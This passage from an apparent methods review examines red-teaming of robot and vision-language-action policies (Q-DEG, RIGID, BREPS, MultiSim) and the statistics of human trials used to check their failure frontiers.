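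A recent example is Q-DEG, the method that Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, built to test robots that pick up and place objects. It alters the scene and leaves any human out of it. Twenty-five numbers describe a scene, including where the objects are, where the camera and the light are, and the colour of the table. The search goes round the following loop:

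1. An optimiser proposes eight scenes. If a scene no longer fits the instruction, for example because the "bowl next to the plate" is now far from the plate, a repair step moves the objects as little as possible to make it fit.
2. The robot attempts the task four times in each scene, which gives a failure rate.
3. The method records the activity inside the robot's network at the start of each attempt and reduces it to two numbers. These place the scene in one of 10,000 cells on a 100 by 100 grid.
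4. The optimiser earns a reward for the amount by which the failure rate exceeds a threshold for that cell, and then the threshold rises.

The search spreads out because each cell's threshold rises slowly. Suppose a scene with a failure rate of 0.75 lands in an empty cell. The threshold there is 0, so the reward is 0.75. The threshold then moves a tenth of the way from 0 to 0.75, so the next equally bad scene in that cell gets a reward of 0.675. After ten such scenes, the reward for another would be only about 0.26, so the optimiser does better by searching other cells.

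Zhao and colleagues tested Q-DEG on three robot models with a limit of 3,200 attempts, and repeated each search three times. They compared it with random variation around the standard scene and with the same optimiser rewarded only for failures. Q-DEG's scenes were more varied than those from either alternative on all three models, judging by how different the images looked. On two models, the failure-only search found about as many useful scenes as Q-DEG, but they clustered around a few arrangements. Q-DEG found more on the third model, which was the most robust. Zhao and colleagues think that a search can build on varied scenes to reach failures that a direct search can't.

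They also retrained each model on its own successful attempts in the scenes from one search, then tested it on scenes held back from all three searches. Doing this would have helped with the retrained scratching robot. Averaged over the held-back scenes and the standard tasks, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate rose from 61 per cent to 79 per cent with Q-DEG's scenes, 70 per cent with the random scenes and 65 per cent with those from the failure-only search. The gains were uneven. For the weakest model, π₀-FAST, success on held-back Q-DEG scenes rose only from 54.8 to 56.1 per cent, and success on the standard tasks fell from 96.8 to 89.6 per cent.

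Q-DEG can also miss consistent failures, because a scene where the robot fails all four attempts gets a failure score of 0, the same as a scene where it never fails. Zhao and colleagues chose this rule because they want scenes that the robot can sometimes manage and can learn from, but for a tester it is a serious omission. A scene where the robot fails nine times in ten has a 66 per cent chance (0.9⁴) of producing four failures and being discarded. In their appendix, they drew scenes evenly from the whole permitted range, and the robots failed so consistently that after 3,200 attempts the count of useful scenes was 0 for π₀-FAST, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and 179 for the third model. Someone who saw only the count of 0 might conclude that the robot had no failures in that range. A tester who uses Q-DEG should keep the scenes with four failures in a separate list and check by other means whether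 the task is possible in them.

The grid has weaknesses too. Its two numbers carry only about half of the variation in the network's activity, so two scenes that differ in the other half can land in the same cell, which keeps only one of them. The numbers also come from the start of the attempt, before anything has gone wrong, so a robot that drops the bowl could look identical to one that knocks over the plate. At four attempts per scene, 3,200 attempts cover 800 scenes, which leaves at least 92 per cent of the cells empty. An empty cell could be safe or impossible to reach, or the search may never have tried it.

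### Covering the failures as well as the frontier

Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, argue that a search for the frontier won't pick up most kinds of failure along the way. With two scores, the failures usually fill an area of the plot, such as everything with adversarialness above 0.40 and naturalness above 0.60, while the frontier is a line along the edge of that area. The better a search is at finding the frontier, the more closely its results gather on that line and the less they cover the rest of the area.

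They tested this on an automated parking system and on a network that classifies handwritten digits. In the parking scenario, a pedestrian crosses the car's path, and the search varies the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and when the pedestrian sets off. The two scores are how close the car comes to the pedestrian and its speed at that point. For each system, they used three definitions of failure, each stricter than the last.

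To measure coverage, they first ran each system on an even grid of inputs and kept the inputs that failed. They then averaged the distance from each of these to the nearest failure the search had found. Suppose the failing grid inputs are at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on a line. A search that finds fifty failures, all at 0.2, has an average distance of 0.3. A search that finds only two, at 0.3 and 0.7, has an average distance of 0.1, so it covers the failures better.

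None of the three Pareto-based algorithms covered the failures better than random testing. For the digits, random testing beat the standard genetic algorithm, NSGA-II, under all three definitions of failure. For parking, random testing won under one definition and tied under the two stricter ones. Adding a reward for novelty and a step that brings in new candidates to NSGA-II closed 52.1 per cent of the gap on average, but the modified algorithm still did not beat random testing.

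This is consistent with the success that Arif and colleagues had with selection by dominance, because they measured recovery of the frontier, while Sorokin and colleagues measured coverage of all failures. A tester who needs both an exhaustive frontier and a complete list of failures should plan two searches. It is less clear how far to trust random testing to produce the complete list. Sorokin and colleagues' study covers two systems, and its measure works only where it is practical to run the system across the whole input space. With three inputs, random tests soon fill the space. They are less promising when failures are rare, as the parking results suggest, since random testing was no longer ahead once the failing region shrank. In the pedestrian-detection study described earlier, a genetic algorithm found twice as many collisions as random testing.

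Combinatorial testing covers the inputs without depending on luck or scores. The tester divides each input into levels and picks a set of tests in which every pair of levels from different inputs occurs together at least once. If each of the three parking inputs has ten levels, there are 1,000 combinations, but 100 well-chosen tests include every pair. Those tests will expose any failure that two inputs at the chosen levels are enough to cause. They can miss a failure that needs all three, as a collision with a pedestrian may well do, because the car and the pedestrian have to reach the same place at the same time. A search guided by scores can work toward that coincidence but doesn't guarantee that every pair is tried. The tester can easily combine the two methods by starting the search from the 100 tests. For the scratching robot, the tester would first have to describe the person's motion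 by a few settings, such as reach, speed and length of pauses. These settings would also vary the timing, which RIGID's discriminator ignores.

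## Checking that the scores and the simulator can be trusted

A frontier can enclose every test point and still mislead, because the same scores determine the positions of both the curve and the points. Suppose that a user of the invented robot, whose frontier runs through A, B, D and E, has a tremor. The trembling has an adversarialness of 0.55, but the discriminator gives it a naturalness of only 0.25 because the simulated person who supplied the reference motions never trembled. The point (0.25, 0.55) lies well below D, the wide swing of the arm at (0.30, 0.80), and the care home manager's rule excludes it because the rule covers only motions with a naturalness of 0.60 or more. But trembling is ordinary for this user, and if its naturalness were scored at 0.90, the point would be far above the curve, which is no higher than 0.16 there.

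More test points wouldn't reveal the mistake. The tester has to check the axes separately, and then the simulator.

### Whose movements count as natural

RIGID's reference motions are ten minutes of recordings from one synthetic human. He and colleagues suggest choosing the size of such a set by enlarging it and watching how the discriminator responds to unfamiliar motion. They found 4,000 timesteps reasonable. This makes the discriminator good at recognizing this synthetic human's motion, but doesn't make the synthetic human any more like real people. He and colleagues say their naturalness score is only as good as the model behind it.

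He and colleagues trained four pairs of simulated people and robots, changing only the random seed, and the four people moved differently, though all within a reasonable range. A tester can check whether this affects the scores by scoring one synthetic human's recordings with a discriminator trained on another's. If the recordings score low, the axis measures closeness to one individual. He and colleagues think relying on a standard motion matters less in tasks that have one, such as dressing, where the person has to extend an arm. A person with an itch has more freedom in how to move.

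Three small studies also tested whether people agree with the scores. In each, novices first saw the reference motions and then judged pairs of other motions.

| Raters | Pairs | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 novices | One motion from RIGID and one from a user, with similar naturalness | Which is closer to the reference? | No large difference |
| 5 novices | 30 pairs with naturalness within 0.1 and adversarialness more than 0.3 apart | How well does the robot scratch, and how much danger does it cause? (0 to 7 each) | The more adversarial motion rated as more dangerous |
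| 5 novices | 30 pairs with adversarialness within 0.1 and naturalness more than 0.3 apart | How closely does the motion resemble the reference? (0 to 7) | The more natural motion rated as closer |

He and colleagues call the frontier faithful based on a comparison by 15 novices, but the comparison's design is weak. The interface showed a reference motion beside a single still frame from each of the two motions. A still frame can show where an arm is, but not whether it is jerking, trembling or at rest. Raters who can't tell two motions apart will also show no preference, so the result is equally consistent with a faithful score and with uninformative frames. The discriminator also judges each moment separately, so it ignores timing, and the raters could not have detected this from still frames.

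A finding of "no large difference" also requires enough judgments. Suppose 15 people make one choice each, and people in general would pick the user's motion 70 per cent of the time. A standard significance test would need at least 12 of the 15 to agree, so it would detect the preference only about 30 per cent of the time. The raters in the actual study answered several questions each, which helps. A better design would state in advance how large a preference is acceptable, and would include some pairs that clearly differ, to show that the raters can see a difference.

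The resemblance ratings come closer to that, because the raters had to notice a difference and did. They support the order of the naturalness scores when two motions' scores differ by more than 0.3, but not when the gap is smaller, such as the 0.10 between B and C in the invented example. All 150 ratings also come from only five people.

In the danger study, He and colleagues subtracted the scratching score from the danger score and treated the result as a measure of danger. If a rater gives two motions the same danger score of 2, but scores one 5 for scratching and the other 1, the combined scores are −3 and 1, although the rater thought both equally dangerous. The study is therefore fair evidence that adversarialness tracks how badly things go overall, which is what the reward measures. A tester who wants to learn about danger should report the two scores separately.

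None of the three studies tested whether the synthetic human moves like a person. Raters judged how closely users' motions matched recordings of the synthetic human, and those users had watched three of the recordings and been told to do something similar in their own way. A direct test would show raters full videos, include movements from people who had never seen the recordings, and ask whether someone with an itch might move like this. Some raters should be people who need such a robot, or their carers, since a novice may mistake a tremor for a simulation fault.

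### One scorer for every point

Dominance compares numbers, so the numbers have to be measured in the same way. RIGID trains a separate discriminator in each of its 54 runs, and these can score the same motion differently. Suppose a certain way of reaching makes up a share q of the reference motion and a share p of the adversarial human's motion. The ideal discriminator output for that reach is (p − q) / (p + q). If q is 10 per cent and p is 5 per cent in one run, the output is −0.33, and the reach counts as natural. If p is 30 per cent in another run, the output is 0.5, and the same reach counts as unnatural.

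With perfect training, scores from separate discriminators would be comparable across runs, because each discriminator measures how far its own adversarial human has moved from the reference. In practice, some discriminators will have trained better than others. The argument also doesn't cover the users and the expert, who took part in none of the 54 runs, so no discriminator trained against them. He et al. still put them on the same naturalness axis, as they did with the adversaries from the search that used maximum mean discrepancy. Some discriminator must have scored them, but the paper doesn't say which one, or whether it also scored RIGID's own points.

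If it did not, the claim that RIGID's points dominate the users' points compares scores that were measured in different ways. Anyone who wants to rely on that claim should check this in the code, which He and colleagues link to from their project page.

The paper also describes the plotted score in two ways, as the share of motions with an output below 0 in the main text and as the discriminator's mean prediction in the appendix. If "prediction" means the raw output, the two measures can rank people differently. For example, if one person's three motions get outputs of −0.1, −0.1 and 0.9, and another's get −0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the first person is more natural by the share (two thirds against one third), but the second is more natural by the mean (−0.23 against 0.23, where lower is more natural).

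A tester can avoid these problems by saving the motions from every user and expert run, training one discriminator to separate the whole collection from the reference, and scoring everything with that discriminator once it is frozen. The tester can then check how far to trust the result by training a second discriminator from another seed. If a user's point is below the curve with one and above it with the other, the comparison is inconclusive. AUCs for different robots are also comparable only if they all come from the same discriminator.

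### Starting from real people

A fixed formula fitted to human data would solve the problems of the simulated reference and the shifting scorer. Moskalenko, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026) built one in *BREPS* for image-segmentation models, which trace an object's outline after a user draws a box around it. Developers usually test these models with the tightest box that fits the object. Before building the formula, Moskalenko and colleagues found out what boxes people draw.

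The researchers collected 25,000 boxes from 2,500 people, 50 for each of 500 images, half on desktop computers and half on phones. Each participant saw the image for three seconds, then the target region alone for another three, and then drew the box on the full image from memory, because an outline left on the screen would have influenced where people drew. For every box, the researchers computed a distance from the tightest box, which grows as the two overlap less, as their centres move apart and as their proportions differ more. They then fitted a gamma distribution with shape 1.789 and scale 0.121 to these distances. The height of its curve at a given distance is the measure of realism.

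They searched for harmful boxes only after this. The search starts from the tightest box and takes 50 steps. Each step shifts the edges to increase the model's error, while a realism term with a weight of 0.1 pulls the box back towards distances that people commonly produce. λ in RIGID controls the same kind of trade-off. On the fitted curve, a distance of 0.60 is about 15 times less common than a distance of 0.10, so its penalty is 0.27 larger. The more distant box is therefore worth choosing only if it adds at least 0.27 to the error, which is on a scale from 0 to 1.

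Across 15 models and 10 datasets, the boxes found this way reduced the overlap between the model's outline and the true one by 30 per cent on average, compared with the tightest box. Real users' boxes already produced a spread of about 15 per cent in this overlap. A box's distance from the tightest one was a poor guide to the damage, with correlations of 0.4 or less on most datasets, and moving an edge by a single pixel could change the outline considerably. A tester who assumed that small departures from normal input do little harm would have missed this.

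The realism score also has a weakness, because it reduces a box to a single distance. A box that is too large and a box that is off to one side can have the same distance, even if people often draw the first and never draw the second. For one version of the model SAM 2.1, on the image collection ADE20K, the tightest boxes gave an overlap of 77.7 per cent and the search's worst boxes gave 22.7. On a smaller sample from that collection, real users' boxes averaged 68.6, with a typical spread of about 15 points between users. The search may have found boxes that people rarely draw or that nobody would draw, and the main text reports no study in which people rated them. The user study has 50 human boxes for each image, so the researchers could at least measure how close each box the search finds on those images is to the nearest human box.

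This method couldn't be copied directly to an assistive robot. A box is four numbers, and the user draws it before the model responds, while an arm movement lasts 100 timesteps and depends on what the robot does. Describing such movements takes far more data, and recordings of people with one robot may not describe how they would move with another. The steps would still be the same, in the same order. Researchers would record people, fit the measure of naturalness to the recordings, search, and then ask other people about what the search found.

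### Harm beyond the end of the scale

The adversarialness axis needs a simpler check. He and colleagues convert the robot's negative reward by

adversarialness = (negative reward − 200) / 1,200

Values below 0 become 0, and values above 1 become 1. They chose the range, 200 to 1,400, by making various natural and adversarial motions by hand in virtual reality and noting the average results.

Suppose two motions produce negative rewards of 1,500 and 2,500. The formula gives 1.08 and 1.92, and clipping reduces both to 1. The motions then tie on the plot, even though the second might involve several more blows to the body. If the first motion has a naturalness of 0.55 and the second has 0.50, the first dominates the second, and the worse failure drops off the frontier. Without clipping, neither would dominate the other.

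Clipping can also hide evidence against the search. If RIGID's worst motion at a naturalness of 0.50 produced a raw reward of 1,500 and a user's motion at the same naturalness produced 2,500, the user would have found a much worse failure, but both would appear at the same point at the top of the plot. Clipping could also hide an advantage of the search, because a failure far worse than those the researchers provoked by hand would still be plotted at 1. The tester should count the points at exactly 1 and plot them again with their raw rewards. This doesn't require a new search, because He and colleagues apply the clipping when they compute the plotted score.

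### Failures that exist only in the simulator

Reliable scores don't help if the simulator gets the physics wrong. A jerk of the forearm might send the robot spinning only because the simulator handles sudden contact badly. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) measured how often failures in driving software depend on the simulator. They tested three lane-keeping neural networks in three simulators, BeamNG, Donkey and Udacity. On one road, the same network kept the car in its lane in Udacity but not in the other two.

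Their method, MultiSim, drives every candidate road in two simulators during the search. A genetic algorithm favours roads where the car strays far from the centre of the lane by similar amounts in both simulators, and roads that differ from earlier ones. The researchers checked the failures by grouping the roads by curvature and number of turns, picking up to three from each group, and driving each one five times in the third simulator, which the search had not used. They counted a failure as valid only if the car left the lane all five times.

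On average, 70 per cent of MultiSim's failures were valid, against 47 per cent for searches in a single simulator, so more than half of the single-simulator failures did not recur consistently in the other simulators. A method that searches in two simulators separately and then swaps the results reached 65 per cent. These figures come from the paper's introduction; a later summary seems to reverse the 47 and 65 per cent figures.

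The comparison favours MultiSim somewhat. Its failures had already occurred in two simulators and only had to recur in a third, while failures from a single simulator had to recur in both of the others. MultiSim also didn't always find more valid failures. For DAVE-2, one of the networks, searching in Udacity alone found about as many as the best pair of simulators. A tester with a small budget could reasonably search in one simulator and rerun the failures in another. The reruns would add little time. In the study, the searches took about 1,395 hours, and checking more than 6,000 failures took a little over 25.

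The share of failures that were valid depended heavily on which simulators were paired. With BeamNG and Donkey, it was 99 and 98 per cent for two of the networks, but only about 25 per cent for the third. BeamNG and Udacity reached 80 per cent for that third network. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that BeamNG and Donkey expose faults in control because their physics differ, while BeamNG and Udacity expose faults in perception because they draw the scene differently. This explanation came after the results, but it is a sensible starting point for choosing a second simulator. The scratching robot receives positions and forces instead of images, so its second simulator should differ mainly in how it computes contact. Assistax, the faster simulator mentioned earlier, might work if engineers can match the robot, the chair and the readings the policy expects.

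The tester also has to decide whether to carry over the person's recorded motion, the adversarial human policy, or both. Replaying the motion shows whether that exact motion still causes harm. Running the policy lets the simulated person react to the robot again, which tests the behaviour more fairly, but the policy may itself break down when the physics change. Doing both makes it easier to tell these cases apart.

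Simulators can share a mistake, so agreement between them does not prove that a failure is real. Sorokin and colleagues did not test a real car. A failure that appears in only one simulator may also be real, if that simulator is the accurate one. Physical trials provide better evidence. In *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Bhatt (2023) reports that failures from a simulated search could be reproduced in real interactions between people and robots. This shows that such a search can find real failures, but not what share of a frontier is real.

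### The order of the checks

These checks should come before people try to beat the frontier, because a point they add to the plot means little if the plot is faulty. It makes sense to start with the checks that need only saved data, and to write down beforehand what result would count as failing each check.

1. Score every saved motion again with one frozen discriminator, and look at the raw rewards behind any clipped points. If this changes which points lie above the curve, stop and correct the plot. The search itself can stand.
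2. Rerun the frontier's policies, first in the same simulator with new random seeds and then in a second one. If most of the failures disappear, stop using the frontier as evidence about the robot, whether it looks good or bad. Keep the vanished failures on the repair list until someone can explain them, since dropping a real one could injure a user.
3. Record ordinary movements from people like the future users and score them. If many get a low naturalness, stop and build a new reference set from such recordings. Rescoring is not enough here, because the adversarial humans learned to imitate the wrong motion, so the search has to start again.
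4. Show raters full videos of motions from across the plot. If they can't put motions with very different naturalness scores in the right order, stop and replace the measure, which again means a new search. If they agree on naturalness but rate a motion with low adversarialness as dangerous, the fault is in the reward, and the robot may have learned from that same reward in training. The engineers would then have to correct the reward and retrain the robot before anyone searches it for failures again.

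## Testing the frontier against novice users and an expert

Once the scores are sound, the tester can ask people to try to beat the frontier. He et al. did this with eight novices, one expert and two robot policies, both trained with vanilla RL but from different random seeds. The participants used a virtual reality headset and a hand controller, so the robot could not hurt them.

The novices had never used this robot in virtual reality. He and colleagues explained the task and its physical limits, showed them three episodes in which the robot successfully helped the synthetic human, and asked them to make similar movements in their own way. These sessions imitated ordinary daily use. The expert, one of the paper's authors, tried to cause collisions. These attempts were meant to represent a wider range of users and longer use.

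Every point from the novices and the expert fell under the curve, for both robots. He and colleagues write that the results "suggest that RIGID is more effective at finding edge cases than manual efforts". They reason that people's points should lie under the curve if it is exhaustive, as these did, but they say elsewhere that RIGID can only approximate the frontier. In the abstract, they also report evidence that the AUC, their measure of robustness, predicts performance in deployment, and the trial bears on that claim too.

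### What a point under the curve can show

If the scores are right, a single human point above the curve would have shown that the search was not exhaustive. The points below the curve support exhaustiveness only to the extent that these people were likely to find a gap if there was one.

Suppose the curve has a gap that one user in 20 would hit during a session. The chance that eight users all miss it is 0.95⁸, or 66 per cent. If a tester starts with even odds that such a gap exists and none of the eight users hits one, the tester should be only about 60 per cent sure that there is no gap. If half of all users would hit the gap, the chance that all eight miss it is 0.4 per cent, so a trial in which nobody hits it would practically rule it out.

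The instructions made users even less likely to find a failure. People who have just watched the robot succeed, and who copy what they saw, will mostly make natural motions that the robot handles well. These motions fall in the corner of the plot, away from the failures in the middle.

Erickson, Gu and Kemp (2020), in *Assistive VR Gym*, gave their participants more freedom. They built the virtual-reality platform that the RIGID trial used, and tested it with eight people on four tasks, including scratching and feeding. To get a wide range of movement, they told people what to accomplish, such as drinking from the cup, but not how. Robots that had been trained only in simulation performed poorly. In pilot tests with lab members, some had failed even to move closer to the person's body. The simulated people in training had a fixed height and always bent at the waist in the same way, while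 real people varied in both. After retraining with varied torsos and waists, the robots scored about the same in simulation as before but did much better with people. So eight users can expose a serious failure that simulation missed, if the failure is common and the users can move freely.

The tester also has to decide in advance what "above the curve" means. With the invented frontier from earlier, a user's point at naturalness 0.85 and adversarialness 0.10 would be under the straight line from A to B, which is at 0.27 there. But no found behaviour would dominate it, because A is more natural but less harmful, and the others are less natural. Requiring a found behaviour to dominate each user's point is therefore the stricter test, and He and colleagues claim that their points pass it. A tester who adopts it should allow a small margin for noise and count harmful breaches separately, since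 a user for whom the robot works almost perfectly can also land just outside a sparse frontier.

Averaging a user's episodes can also hide an extreme one. If adversarialness is 0.10 in nine episodes and 0.90 in the tenth, the average is only 0.18. Plotting each episode separately avoids this, but then one unlucky human episode is compared with search results averaged over many. He and colleagues refer to people's trajectories lying under the curve, which suggests that they plotted single episodes. If so, the comparison put the search at a disadvantage, and it is somewhat more impressive that people's trajectories stayed under its curve. The fairest plot would show single episodes for both.

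The tester should also look at the failures people found that fall under the curve, because the search may never have produced failures of that kind. Each one has four possible outcomes.

| Where the human failure lies | The search had found this kind | The search had not found this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Above the frontier | The frontier is too low | The frontier is too low and the failure list is incomplete |
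| On or under the frontier | Nothing new about completeness | The frontier stands, but the failure list is incomplete |

He and colleagues report where the human points lay, but not whether any of the failures were of a new kind. The expert found that extending an arm could send one of the robots into an unstable spin. The search found a small jerk of the arm that also sets the robot spinning. The two failures may have the same cause, in which case one repair might fix both. If they don't, the expert found a failure that needs its own repair, even though its point was dominated.

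### How many users a tester needs

A clean trial can still put a limit on how common breaches are. Let p be the share of users who would produce a point above the curve in a session like the trial's. If the users are independent draws from the same population, the chance that none of n users does so is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The larger p is, the less likely a clean trial becomes. The usual 95 per cent bound is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5 per cent:

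(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For eight users this gives 31 per cent. If more than that share of such users could breach the curve, a trial of eight would find no breach less than one time in 20. The trial would often miss smaller shares.

| Independent users, none above the curve | Upper bound on the share who could breach it |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
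| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For larger trials, doctors use the shortcut 3/n when a complication has not yet occurred. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives it for more than 30 patients. With eight users it would give 37.5 per cent, so a small trial needs the exact formula.

Whether a bound of 31 per cent is low enough depends on the decision. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, use the same formula to plan early drug trials. In their example, up to 31 per cent of patients on a cancer drug suffer some permanent hearing loss, and researchers want to know whether a second treatment might prevent it. If seven patients receive both treatments and none loses hearing, the researchers can conclude with 90 per cent confidence that the rate is below 31 per cent. That is adequate for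 Carter and Woolson's purpose, which is to choose treatments that deserve a proper trial. In a care home with 100 residents, however, the bound from eight users would allow about 31 of them to do something that the frontier was supposed to rule out.

Even this assumes that all eight novices tried each robot, which the paper doesn't state. If four used one robot and four the other, the bound for each robot would be 53 per cent.

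The bound also covers only people like those in the trial, who receive the same instructions and use the robot for the same length of time. A trial with fifty-nine students who copy a demonstration would provide little evidence about residents with tremors. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, includes the same formula with a warning that it doesn't establish robustness when conditions change.

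If someone breaches the curve, the search has missed some failures, but the tester may still want to know how common breaches are. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses a general version of the bound, which allows for any number of failures, to decide whether to accept a control policy from an outside supplier. If one of eight users breaches the curve, this version gives an upper bound of 47 per cent on the breach rate.

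After a breach, the tester will probably extend the search or redraw the curve to include the new point. The count of clean users then has to restart at zero. The user who breached the old curve lies under the new one only because the tester moved it, so counting that user as clean would be circular.

### Ten attempts by one person

If each of the eight users scratches ten times, the 80 episodes aren't independent, because a person who keeps the elbow tucked in during one episode will probably do so in the next nine. People also learn, and someone whom the robot has just bumped may hold the arm differently from then on. If the episodes were independent, the bound on the share with a breach would be 3.7 per cent.

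In a simulator, the tester can prevent this. GS and colleagues start every episode from a freshly drawn state with new noise, and they reset the simulator so that nothing carries over, which can't be done with a person. Some robot tests have a similar problem. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial tasks, starts each job from whatever state the previous jobs left behind, so it advises testers to count whole runs or to allow for the dependence between jobs.

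*The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* shows how large the error can be with an example of two rats, each measured ten times. The test is whether the rats come from a population with an average of 50. Treating the measurements as 20 independent ones gives a p-value of 0.00000027, which looks like overwhelming evidence that they don't. The correct analysis, based on two rats, gives 0.287, which is not significant.

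Repeated episodes do carry some extra information, and statisticians estimate how much with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (observations per person − 1) × correlation between one person's observations

Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent observations. *A longitudinal cohort study of soil-transmitted helminth infections* used this calculation for 880 children with four test scores each. With an estimated correlation of 0.2, the design effect was 1.6, so the 3,520 scores were equivalent to 2,200 independent ones. For the scratching robot, a correlation of 0.5 would make 80 episodes equivalent to about 15 independent ones, and a correlation of 1 would make them equivalent to eight.

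A clean trial, in which nobody breaches the curve, can't be used to estimate the correlation. Every observation is the same, so the data can't show whether breaches would have come from a few people or many. The safe choice is to count people rather than episodes. More episodes per person still help, because they give each person more chances to run into a rare failure.

### What the expert's attempt adds

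The expert shouldn't be counted in n. Doing so would lower the bound from 31 to 28 per cent, but the formula assumes that each person is drawn at random from the users in question. He and colleagues chose the expert for knowing the system and told them to attack it. This makes the expert more likely than a novice to find a gap, so the expert's failure to find one could be stronger evidence than the same result from several novices. How much stronger depends on the expert's skill and effort, which nobody measured.

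A tester could measure how well an expert finds missing failures by removing one region of the frontier that the search found, such as everything near B, and showing the expert the reduced curve. An expert who finds the missing region within an hour is a useful check on the rest of the curve. If the expert doesn't find it, their failure to get above the rest of the curve is only weak evidence that the search missed nothing there.

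The expert also had a different goal. RIGID searched for harm at a given loss of naturalness, whereas the expert was trying to cause collisions. On the project page, He and colleagues say that the expert could make the robot fail, but that the failures tended to be exaggerated and unnatural, as one would expect from someone with no reason to move naturally. Failures were therefore not hard to find by hand unless they had to be natural, and it isn't clear that anyone asked the expert to look for natural ones.

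The expert's best-known failure involved extending an arm, which is not an exaggerated motion in front of a robot that is meant to scratch it. If the motion scored low on naturalness, that may be because the synthetic human rarely made it. In that case, the expert lost to the search because of the reference motions.

The equipment may have added to this handicap. On the platform that Erickson and colleagues built, each hand-held controller reports a hand's position and orientation as six numbers, and the software computes seven joint angles from them. Many elbow positions fit the same hand position and orientation, so the software must select one. If it selects elbow positions that the synthetic human never used, the discriminator will score the person's motion as less natural than it was, which makes the point easier to dominate. The person also can't test a failure that depends on moving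 the elbow while the hand stays still. Simulated people don't have these limits because they aren't steered through controllers. A third tracker strapped to the elbow would remove most of this difference.

A better trial would use several experts from outside the research team. They would see the current frontier on screen and both scores after each attempt, and would be paid for every point above the frontier. The organisers would ask them to spread their attempts over different levels of naturalness, to test the whole frontier.

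### How much effort each side spent

The 54 training runs behind each frontier add up to about 31 million timesteps. He and colleagues give 15 seconds as the length of 100 timesteps, which makes 1,296 hours of simulated interaction, or 54 days without a break. (At Assistive Gym's usual ten steps a second, it would be 864 hours.)

The paper doesn't report how many episodes the novices or the expert completed, or how long they spent. In the earlier study on the same platform, by Erickson and colleagues, each participant completed 16 trials of 20 seconds, a little over five minutes in all. If the nine people in the RIGID trial did the same, they had 48 minutes with the robot between them, and the search had about 1,600 times as much. Even an expert who spent a 40-hour week in the headset would have had 3 per cent of the search's time with the robot.

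These hours are not equally valuable. A simulated person spends much of the training learning to move at all, while an expert already knows how to move and has some idea of what makes a robot fail. At an assumed price of 5 cents per core-hour, the 648 core-hours for a frontier cost about 32 dollars, probably less than an hour of the expert's time. That leaves out the engineers' work in getting the training to run reliably, which could easily cost more than everything else combined.

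He and colleagues could get a better comparison by adding their 54 existing runs to the plot one at a time and noting when the curve first covers every human point. If six runs were enough, the search beat these people with 72 core-hours and 144 hours of simulated interaction. If it took 50, a slightly smaller search would not have covered every point. Similarly, recording the time of each human attempt would show whether people's worst results were still getting worse when the session ended.

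The trial gives reasonable evidence for a fairly narrow version of the first of the three claims. For two robots on one task, a search that could easily make many attempts found failures that dominated everything nine people produced, judged by scores the search was built to optimise. A team that can run the search should do so, even if the comparison was unequal. But the trial doesn't show that the search would beat an expert who had as much time with the robot and was trying to move naturally.

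The claim of exhaustiveness has much less support. The eight novices were copying a demonstration, so they had little chance of finding a gap, and the expert's chance of finding one is unknown.

### Whether the AUC predicts how a robot will do with people

The claim about deployment is based on a comparison of two robots. The expert remarked that the first was easier to break, simply by extending an arm. The first robot also had the larger AUC, so He and colleagues take the remark as anecdotal evidence that RIGID had correctly identified the more robust policy.

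A measure unrelated to robustness would rank two robots correctly half the time, three robots one time in six, and four robots one time in 24. So even a perfect ranking needs at least four robots before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. He and colleagues include four kinds of robot in their AUC table but report human tests only on vanilla policies. PALM would have been an especially good test, because people should have found it easier to break than vanilla RL if its doubtful AUC was right.

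The expert's expectations could also bias their opinion, and the paper doesn't report whether the expert knew the AUCs before trying the robots. In a repeat, someone else should randomize the order of the robots and hide the AUCs until the expert has ranked them. It would also help to record a count, such as the number of attempts before the first collision.

A robot that is hard to attack won't necessarily perform well in deployment, where most people want it to succeed. The novices' sessions are closer to deployment, but He and colleagues don't report whether the novices had more trouble with the first robot. A trial with eight people could have detected only a very large difference. According to *Physical AI*, telling a success rate of 60 per cent from one of 70 per cent takes about 356 independent trials for each policy, at the usual 5 per cent significance level and with an 80 per cent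 chance of detecting the difference. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), a guide to evaluating robot policies, gives an example with numbers closer to this trial's, in which one policy succeeds in 15 of 18 attempts (83 per cent) and another in 11 of 17 (65 per cent). The guide's method, which treats all success rates as equally likely beforehand, still gives the second policy roughly a one in nine chance of being better.

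A care home manager choosing between two robots therefore shouldn't assume that the one with the lower AUC will be safer with residents. The other robot's higher AUC is a reason to examine its failures more closely and to have people try both robots.

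## What other comparisons of people and search have found

In the scratching trial, people and the search worked separately, and the search did better on its own scores. In other studies they have more often worked together, with a person choosing where to look and an optimiser searching there. These studies compare people and search less directly, but they show more clearly which parts of the job people do well.

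### Choosing where to deform an object

*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests robots by changing the shape of the objects they manipulate. The method starts from a 3D model of an object that the robot normally copes with, such as a screwdriver. Some points on the model's surface serve as handles, which move, and others as anchors, which stay fixed. An algorithm smoothly bends the rest of the surface to follow the handles.

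An optimiser then searches for handle movements that make the robot fail. It tries ten shapes in each of ten rounds, testing each shape by running the robot in simulation many times (64 grasps in the grasping task). It keeps the shapes on which the robot did worst and changes about half of their handle movements at random to make the next ten. The search takes between half an hour and four hours on one graphics card.

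The paper compares handles chosen by a vision-language model with handles chosen by a person. The model, a network that takes in images and text, receives four views of the object with numbered candidate points. It proposes several sets of handles and ranks them by how realistic the resulting objects would be and how likely they are to make the robot fail. The paper doesn't say who chose the handles by hand or how many people did so.

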